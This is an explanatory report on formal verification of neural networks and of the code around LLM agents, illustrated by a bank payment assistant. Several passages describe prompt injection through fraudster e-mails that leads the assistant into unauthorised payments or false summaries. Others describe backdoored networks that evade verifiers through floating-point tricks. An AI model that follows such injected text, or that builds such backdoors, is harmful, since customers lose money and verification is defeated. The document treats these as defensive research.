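Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Their proof shows how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind, called 3-SAT, into a network and a property. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Then the expression

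1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU can therefore compute "a or b or c". By combining such units, they build a network that has an input of the kind the verifier is searching for exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve all these puzzles quickly too, and most computer scientists think that is impossible.

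The recipient of a verification result can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists has no such simple check, so the recipient has to trust the verifier or ask for a proof that a separate program can check.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, writes the network and the negation of the property as a system of equations and inequalities, then searches for a solution. As it searches, it temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output disagree, and repairs these disagreements one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often determine the states of the rest.

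### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which might not fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out an error between the cases tried.

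| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
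| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

They proved three more properties, each for a single network. The first property in the table took the longest, at about four and a half days of computing for its 41 proofs.

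The two properties were false for different reasons. For the last one in the table, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other property was too strict, like the bank's rule that forbade a legitimate refund. The 35 networks that violated it behaved acceptably. They are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

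Katz and colleagues also tested one network's local robustness around five inputs. The network was robust around three of them at δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried, and one of those proofs took four hours. Around the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

All these results relate the numbers that enter a network to the advice that comes out. They take the distance and speeds as given, so if a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance but not the actual one. They also don't show that the aircraft or its remote pilot will follow the advice in time. Nor had anyone proved that following these networks' advice prevents a collision, even when the sensors are accurate. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on that question.

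### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tools run on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools from 11 teams. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

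Verifying the aircraft networks is now routine. The competition has 186 tasks based on the original ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 tasks and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks, or 94%. Finding a counterexample counts as solving a task, and 1,182 of the tool's answers were counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds like those in the tiny example, and runs on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on five groups of tasks.

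| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| A large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

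A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network without difficulty, although some of that network's tasks change only a single pixel. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, which are about a hundredth of the size and reduce most of their internal values to +1 or −1. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 tasks for a group of image-generating networks, which have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary.

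The 94% is weak evidence of how many networks in ordinary use could pass. Some proposers simplify their networks so that verifiers can handle them, others leave out the easy cases, and the participants vote on which groups of tasks enter the main track. Sentence classifiers make up almost a third of that track. On a group that its proposer selected partly because α,β-CROWN had struggled with similar tasks, the tool solved 38 out of 60.

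The networks in that harder group were trained to make proofs possible, which lowered their accuracy. One sorts small photos into ten classes and labels 84% of the test photos correctly. For 66% of the photos, a verifier could prove that the network's label is correct and stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, cite this loss of accuracy as a reason such training has seen limited practical use. A bank would have to decide whether being able to prove more of a filter's verdicts justifies more mistakes on ordinary mail.

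The sentence classifiers are the networks in the competition most similar to the bank's filter. Their proposers suggest using such verified networks to screen inputs before they reach a larger language model. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. For each sentence, the proposers generated variations by adding typing errors, changing words or rephrasing the whole sentence. A language model converted these variations into lists of numbers, and the region X is the smallest box that contains them all.

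A proof for such a box covers only the small network, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that converts the sentences. The bank could test the listed variations one by one without a verifier, so the proof adds coverage of the rest of the box. Some points in the box may correspond to no sentence, and a counterexample at one of those points is harmless. A fraudster's own rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

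Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers rejected. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Most of the rejected answers came from Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its two developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. A clean record is weaker evidence that a tool's proofs are correct than that its counterexamples are, because the organisers can check a proof only if they know the right answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample.

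### How rounding can break a proof

The tiny example used exact arithmetic, but computers normally store numbers to a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point. Szász and colleagues show how this can produce a wrong answer. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of the steps also matters, since a 32-bit program gets 1 if it subtracts before adding 1.

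Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added checks on the accumulated error but acknowledged that the checks do not guarantee soundness.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. For a trained network, they found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that Jia and Rinard's counterexamples lay near artificial images, and presents counterexamples inside the supposedly safe region around unaltered test images.

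According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that attacks verifiers by causing numerical errors in the optimisation software some of them use. They also found a way to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, into any network. When Szász and colleagues tried this attack on eight verifiers, it fooled three.

Szász and colleagues then exploited a different weakness. Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves something about the network as a mathematical function, but the bank runs the network on a particular machine. They added a few units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These units compute sums like the one with 16,777,216, and their output reveals the machine's number format or the order in which it adds. If the output matches the attacker's choice, the network gives wrong answers.

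The backdoored networks recognised 98.11% of the test digits in normal operation and 0.11% when the trigger was active. For one network, running on a graphics processor, the trigger was processing images one at a time, so an evaluator who tested it in batches of ten would not have noticed the backdoor.

All eight verifiers missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. Of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, all eight caught the easiest and missed the hardest, although the hardest did not activate in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried. The eight include β-CROWN, whose method is part of the 2026 winner.

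How much this matters to the bank depends on where its filter comes from, because the attack needs somebody who can alter the network, such as a dishonest supplier. In a network without a backdoor, rounding errors are usually very small, so a safety margin probably covers them. If a verifier proves that y is at most 0.2 and the filter's limit is 0.3, an error in the sixth decimal place won't push y over the limit. A margin does not stop a backdoor, because the attacker can amplify the difference between 0 and 1 as much as he likes.

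Several repairs exist, but none is complete:

- **Fix the machine.** If the number format, rounding rules and order of addition never vary, a verifier can follow exactly the same steps and its bounds then hold for the deployed network. The bank would have to repeat the proof whenever it changed any of these.
- **Use fixed-point arithmetic.** This format stores a set number of digits after the point, and the rounding error has a known limit that the proof can include.
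- **Check the proof separately.** The verifier writes out its proof and a simpler program checks it. This catches errors in the verifier but not differences between the network on paper and the network in use. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs in a future competition.

Verifying a network in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Machines that change the order of addition from one run to the next are the hardest case, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for these machines.

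The competition's organisers rerun every counterexample with fixed versions of the software. As a compromise, if the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, they still give the tool its points but do not count the result against a tool that claims a proof. One tool can therefore receive credit for proving a property and another for finding a counterexample to it.

### Why language models resist

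For the aircraft networks, "directly ahead" is defined as a range of distances and angles. There is no agreed set of inputs that counts as "harmful requests", just as there is no formal definition of "hostile e-mail", and unsafe outputs are no easier to define. Dolcetti and colleagues note that properties are harder to formalise for models that generate content than for models that choose a label.

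*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking every possible text is not a workable alternative to defining the region. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only run the model has to try all of them in the worst case. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the units of text it processes. It therefore has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of eight tokens, and the bank's e-mails are much longer than that.

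Another idea is to limit how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, such limits become very pessimistic over many layers. They also prevent a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from focusing sharply on the parts of a text that matter.

The models are also too large. Dolcetti and colleagues note that most of the competition's networks have a few million parameters or fewer, while language models can have hundreds of billions. Tight bounds are harder to find for transformers because they multiply values together and use smooth curves where the tiny example had ReLUs.

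Text generation further increases the computation needed for verification. A classifier runs once per input, but a language model runs once per token, and each token it produces becomes part of its next input. If the verifier cannot determine which of two tokens the model will choose, it has to check both continuations. After 20 such steps, it would have over a million possible texts to check.

Research has therefore been limited to small cases. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and listed language models as a topic for future work. The 2026 competition included two transformers that classify small images, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of the test images correctly. Their proposers shrank them and replaced one standard component to make verification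 feasible. The tasks allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness range.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to see whether its most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing an eight-token text change slightly. The method approximates the network and multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampling and deliberate attacks found no false certificate in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. But raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of cases certified for changes of up to 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

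Because the safety factor rests on tests, the result is not a proof in the strict sense. The 450 checks used 150 different texts, so by the 3/n rule up to 2% of similar texts could receive a false certificate. The changes it covers are also probably too small to turn one word into another. For the bank's assistant, a comparable certificate would show that the next token stays the same after a tiny shift in the numbers that represent eight tokens of an e-mail, but it would not cover a different e-mail written by a fraudster.

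## Proving properties of the software around the model

Since nobody can yet prove much about a language model that would matter to the bank, the bank can prove properties of the ordinary code between the model and the money, without assuming anything about the model's output. That code is fairly small and its rules are explicit, so it suits the verification methods engineers already use for other programs. But the proof covers only the actions the code controls.

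### A proof of the cumulative limit

The bank's cumulative limit allows at most £500 to leave a customer's account without approval in any 30 days. To prove that the payment gate enforces it, an engineer first defines the gate's state. For each customer, this is a ledger of unapproved payments with their amounts and times. As before, *T* is the total of the entries from the past 30 days. The assistant can only send the gate a request that contains an account number and an amount *a*. The gate then follows one rule:

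- if *T* + *a* ≤ 500, it sends the payment and adds it to the ledger;
- otherwise, it holds the payment for the approver.

The engineer wants to show that *T* ≤ 500 in every state the gate can reach. There is no limit on the number of requests, so checking the states one at a time would never end, and the usual method is induction. The engineer shows that *T* ≤ 500 at the start, and that no single step leads from a state where this is true to one where it is false. Logicians call a property that passes both checks an inductive invariant.

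| Step | Effect on *T* | Why *T* ≤ 500 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The gate starts | *T* = 0 | 0 ≤ 500 |
| A request fits the limit | *T* becomes *T* + *a* | The gate has just checked that *T* + *a* ≤ 500 |
| A request does not fit | None | It was true before |
| The approver confirms a held payment | None | Approved payments do not enter the ledger |
| Time passes | Old entries drop out | Removing an entry cannot raise the total |

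The last row is wrong, because removing a negative entry raises the total. Suppose a fraudster e-mails a credit note and the assistant enters it as a payment of −£500. *T* falls to −£500. The next day the gate sends the fraudster £1,000 without approval, since that brings *T* to exactly £500. When the credit note drops out of the 30-day window, *T* rises to £1,000. A proof assistant would reject the last row until the engineer added the condition that *a* is above zero, which the gate's code also needs to check. A tester who tried only ordinary invoices would have missed this.

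Real code would probably store the total as a number, *S*, instead of adding up the ledger for every request. The proof then fails for a different reason. Induction has to cover every state in which *T* ≤ 500, including one where *T* is 500 but *S* is 0. In that state the gate would send another £499. Correct code never gets into that state, but the claim *T* ≤ 500 does not exclude it. The engineer therefore proves a stronger claim, that *T* ≤ 500 and *S* = *T*. Every step must now keep *S* equal to *T*, so the proof fails if a programmer resets *S* at midnight. Finding the right stronger claim is often the hardest part of such a proof.

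The language model appears in the proof only as the source of the requests. The gate itself checks every fact the proof uses about a request, so the proof still holds when the bank installs a new model. It may not hold if the bank makes other changes at the same time. For example, letting the assistant issue refunds adds a new kind of step, so the table needs another row. If the new model follows hidden instructions twice as often, the £500 limit still holds, but more customers will lose money up to that limit.

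### Checking a policy before each action

A bank can use a single gate to check each proposed action against many rules. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that trade on financial markets. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs.

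When the agent later proposes a trade, say 50,000 Apple shares, a program intercepts the order and looks up the available capital. It then generates a mathematical claim that the trade satisfies every stored rule. The order goes out only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof of that claim. Otherwise the system blocks the order and records the error for auditors. If the system fails to find a proof for a harmless trade, the firm loses the trade, but no forbidden trade gets through. Rashie assumes that an attacker already controls the LLM, and so treats its output as arbitrary.

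For a simple limit, this adds little to an ordinary comparison in program code. Lean is more useful for proving something about the whole set of rules in advance, such as a maximum for all permitted trades together. The 10% rule limits each trade but sets no useful maximum on the total, which is the same error that let forty payments of £499 through. Ten trades can spend everything if the rule refers to the morning's capital, and 22 trades can spend 90% if it refers to whatever capital is left.

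Rashie claims "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and says the design directly satisfies the US market access rule for brokers. As Rashie quotes it, however, the rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage a firm's risks, and a proof checker cannot decide what is reasonable. Rashie also identifies the translation from English as the main weakness, since an attacker who can influence it may get a bad rule into the system. Lean rejects faulty proofs but accepts any well-formed rule, even one that has 100% where the officer wrote 10%.

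The expected speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. A Lean program takes that long, on average, to evaluate one access request. Checking a proof is a different task and may take longer.

Cedar is a verified policy checker in wide use. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), its users include Cloudflare and MongoDB. Amazon has specified Cedar in Lean and rigorously tests the Rust production code against that specification. A bank that wrote its payment rules in a language like Cedar could rely on the proofs about the Lean version, but tests would be its only evidence that the production code behaves the same way.

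### Tracking where data came from

The £500 limit applies equally to a payment that the customer wanted and one that a fraudster's e-mail requested. Software can distinguish them by recording where each piece of data came from, a method called information-flow control. Each value carries a label, such as "customer", "payee register" or "e-mail", and a value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels. An account number that the assistant copied from an e-mail therefore still has the label "e-mail" when it reaches the gate, and the gate can refuse to pay that account without approval. This method needs no estimate of whether the e-mail is hostile, unlike the monitor of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, which uses a classifier's probabilities.

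The labels are hard to use with an LLM because anything it writes may depend on anything it has read. Once the assistant opened one e-mail, all its later output would need the label "e-mail", and the gate would hold every payment.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that avoids this by using two LLMs. Suppose a customer writes "pay today's invoice from the plumber".

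1. A "privileged" LLM reads only the customer's sentence. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, extracts the amount and account number, and makes one payment.
2. A "quarantined" LLM reads the e-mail and returns the amount and account number. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tracks the label of every value and checks the bank's policy before each use of a tool.

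Hidden instructions to make forty more payments have no effect, because the program contains only one payment. Hidden text could still cause the quarantined LLM to return the fraudster's account number. The interpreter records that this number came from an e-mail, so the policy can require that it match the plumber's entry in the payee register or that the customer confirm it.

The bank's assistant has to go through all the customer's mail rather than pay one named invoice, so its program would be a loop that prepares a payment for each invoice it finds. A fraudster could trigger any number of payment requests by sending more invoices. These requests would all have the label "e-mail", so the policy would have to stop them, either with the register or by sending them to the approver.

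Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, including banking, in which some of the data contains injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. These scores measure usefulness, while the security guarantee depends on the policies and on the interpreter applying the labels correctly. The interpreter is also a program that somebody could verify.

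*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, whose planner chooses each step after the previous one, as most agents do, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance. FIDES puts untrusted results into variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool unopened, or have a separate LLM answer a narrow question about its contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the planner opens the variable, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks any action that requires trusted input. FIDES also labels each value with who may read it, so it can keep a private document from going to the wrong person. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues found that hiding untrusted results in variables let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely.

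Even a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker some influence. Suppose the program pays an invoice today if it is overdue and on Friday otherwise. The sender of the e-mail then decides when the payment goes out. He cannot use that one answer to insert an account number, but he can choose between the actions the program already contains. To track this influence, the software has to label everything that results from the answer as "e-mail", which sends more payments to the approver.

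If the labels are correct, these systems can guarantee that untrusted text alone never causes an action that the policy reserves for trusted input. They can't guarantee that the quarantined LLM read the invoice correctly, since the label is still correct even if the LLM misreads £1,800 as £18,000.

### A monitor with a safe fallback

Blocking an action only helps if it is safe to stop. For an aircraft, switching off the controller may be the most dangerous thing to do. Control engineers use the Simplex architecture for such cases. Normally, a complex controller that nobody can verify runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A runtime monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

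Timing is the difficult part. Suppose a small firm has £6,000 in its account on Monday and has to pay £4,000 in wages on Friday. The bank's fallback is to pay the wages and hold everything else until then. On Tuesday, the assistant prepares a £5,000 payment and the approver confirms it without reading it. A monitor that only checks for an overdraft allows the payment, which leaves £1,000, so the fallback can no longer pay the wages. A monitor that requires £4,000 to remain after each payment would have blocked the £5,000 payment.

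In general, the engineer defines the set *R* of all states from which the fallback can still do its job. The monitor allows an action only if every state it might lead to is in *R*. The proof is another induction:

- the system starts in *R*;
- every action that the monitor allows keeps it in *R*;
- the fallback keeps it in *R* too.

In the example, *R* contains the states with at least £4,000 in the account before payday. The proof also assumes that no money leaves by another route. A £300 direct debit on Wednesday could invalidate the result unless the engineer includes direct debits in the model.

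A monitor can also switch to the fallback when there is evidence that an assumption is false. For example, sixty confirmations in ten minutes suggest that the approver is not reading them. The bank has to choose the threshold by judgement. If it is too low, an ordinary Monday backlog will stop all payments, and a fraudster who only wants to cause disruption can do the same by sending many fake invoices. Customers may then have to pay penalties on real bills that are paid late, so the risk model should include the cost of switching to the fallback.

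### What still gets through

All these designs cover only the actions that pass through the checked interface. The earlier batch job, which sent payments from a file, is one way around it. A browser would be another, because an assistant that can log in to a supplier's website might order goods on the customer's account without requesting a payment through the gate. Before relying on the proof, the bank has to list every route by which the assistant can spend money, and the proof about the gate does not identify those routes.

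The assistant's text can also cause harm without violating any policy. Suppose hidden text makes the assistant write "the plumber confirmed his new account number by phone" in its summary for the approver, who believes it and confirms the payment. Every payment policy still holds, because the gate received a genuine confirmation. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not prevent an injection that only makes a summary false. The bank could label the summary as untrusted on the approver's screen, but he will probably soon stop noticing a label that appears on every payment.

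The rules also permit some harmful payments. If two copies of a £200 bill arrive, the assistant may pay both, and the total is still under £500. A fraudster can also take one payment of £499. The proof gives the bank a maximum for such losses, which it can use in the risk model without estimating any probability. With 100,000 customers, that maximum is £50 million in any 30 days. A supervisor would want to know how likely a loss near that size is, and the bank still needs the failure rates to estimate that.

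### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for most companies. The standard example is seL4, a verified microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of program code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to make such proofs affordable. He argued that a model does little harm by writing a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

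Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a test of this idea on widely used software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point and already defines what counts as a failure. The researchers turned these tests into statements about every possible input up to a certain size. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

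EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length, which is 900 times that of the seL4 proof. Nobody will read all of that, so a reviewer has to read the statements that Claude proved and the assumptions behind the proofs.

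The proofs concern the compiled program, the instructions that a processor executes, so a mistake by the compiler would not go unnoticed. Where a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude patched the code and proved the new version. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists some of the bugs:

- a counter that could drop below zero and cause a decompression program to write outside its memory;
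- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside the permitted range that depends on the order of operations on files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files;
- a logical error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder shows why years of fuzzing had missed such bugs, since few testers generate inputs that large.

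Anthropic limits its claim to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The formal model covers programs that run as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. Most servers use other processors, which run different compiled instructions. The libraries may also have bugs that the fuzz tests' entry points do not reach. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the statements that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

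A proof of this kind would be useful to the bank for the program that opens invoices, because a fraudster controls that program's input completely. Within the proof's formal model, it would rule out a crafted attachment that crashes the program or corrupts its memory, but the program could still misread an amount.

Other reports describe similarly large savings in time and money, though many come from companies that sell the tools. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messenger Signal in half a day for under $500, whereas three specialists had needed five months for a similar task. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into another proof language and proved the translations correct, completing 97% without help. People then solved six very hard ones in about two days of work, and the models did the rest. Theorem estimates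 that the proofs alone would have taken people two and a half years of work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used ordinary consumer AI subscriptions to build a verified system, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks. Its author, a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that others could do the same.

In the largest of these projects, the property to prove was unusually easy to obtain. A program should not crash, and a translation should mean the same as the original. Theorem could even generate its correctness statements automatically, but no program could have generated the bank's 30-day window or the rule that a credit note must not lower *T*.

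### Verifying the systems that run the model

If proofs took less work to produce, they could also cover the software and hardware on which AI models run. In June 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, a report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda and predicts that proofs will secure a substantial part of the vulnerable components, but not remove all risk.

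One such component is the server program that passes customers' requests to a model and returns the replies. A single graphics processor may handle requests from several companies at once, so a fault could expose one company's data to another. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build a server program for language models with machine-checked proofs of correctness. ARIA, a British research agency, funds it under a programme in which AI is expected to do much of the proof work. If the bank rents its LLM, its customers' privacy depends as much on the supplier's server keeping companies' data separate as on the bank's own labels, because the gate's proof does not cover that server.

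The bank may also want to check that the supplier is running the model the bank tested, because the failure rates, unlike the gate's proof, hold only for that model. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs had about 72 times overhead per graphics processor compared with ordinary serving software, so they would be practical for spot checks rather than for every e-mail.

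FlashProve includes a Lean proof that its protocol is sound, but it does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to check the Lean statements against the paper by hand, and the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified.

### What cheaper proofs leave to people

When a proof takes years, a company avoids changing the verified code. According to Inc. Russia, Apple, which verified a cryptographic library, has to be conservative about updates because the audits take so long. If an AI can redo a proof overnight, the bank can verify every new version of its gate, so a late change to the code no longer makes the proof obsolete without anyone noticing.

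Somebody still has to choose the property, and that choice can greatly affect how many bugs a check finds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often one that nobody wrote down. In one method, the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, and looked for bugs where the argument failed. It found all 21 when the researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. Some of the bugs may have been in the model's training data, which could have inflated both results.

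Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the same pattern in their work at a verification company. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a formal model of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they do not think it shows that the code is correct. They think the scarce work is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in the Inc. Russia report that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

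Faults can also lie in software that the proof does not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, similarly told Inc. Russia that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

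## Checking the assumptions behind a proof

The fault in the Lean runtime illustrates an objection that the philosopher James Fetzer raised in 1988. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which makes a physical machine do something. Logic can establish facts about the algorithm, but the machine's behaviour also depends on physical causes, which nobody can deduce from axioms. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable and generally applicable way to guarantee how programs perform.

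*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter from his critics to the magazine that had printed his article, accused him of wrongly assuming that verification aims to give an absolute guarantee. He was right that every proof about a running system rests on assumptions about the machine, but such a proof can still be worth having. If their assumptions hold, the proofs for the microkernel seL4 rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks, null pointer errors and several other common kinds of bug in its code. The bank therefore needs to know which of these assumptions fail in practice, and how often.

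### Where the bugs were

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when a server crashes or the network loses a message. The protocols for doing this are hard to program correctly. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of which were in the verified protocols.

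| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out the same request twice would still have met the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

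The connecting code, the specification and the supporting tools typically come to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues say bugs are concentrated there because a bug in verified code goes undetected only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides that exact bug, while in the connecting code a single mistake is enough. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made a server crash or hang. One of them surfaced in a function generated from verified code, which ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it used.

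Another of the 11 could easily occur at the bank. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it did not check for them in the data clients sent. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first. Verdi also matched answers to requests only by their order, so after such an attack, later requests got the wrong answers.

Suppose the bank's gate sends held payments to the approver's screen as lines of text and matches his answers to payments by their order. An invoice with a line break in the supplier's name appears on the screen as two payments. The approver gives two answers where the gate expects one, and each later answer goes to the payment after the one he meant. His "yes" to the plumber's bill may release a £5,000 payment to a fraudster. The property "no payment leaves unless the approver has confirmed it" still holds in the gate's model, because the gate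 received a confirmation. The bank can prevent this by including the payee and amount in every confirmation.

The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew the specification did not cover duplicates, but they did not consider this a bug because their definition of correctness did not require duplicates to be discarded. Anyone building a payment system on IronFleet would have needed to know which definition the developers had used.

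Two tool bugs together made IronFleet's verification tools accept every program, even one that asserted something false. The prover that came with IronFleet could not start, because its 64-bit program had 32-bit libraries. The tool that read the verifier's output stopped reading too early and missed the message about the crash. The bank can guard against this by checking before each run that its verifier rejects a false statement.

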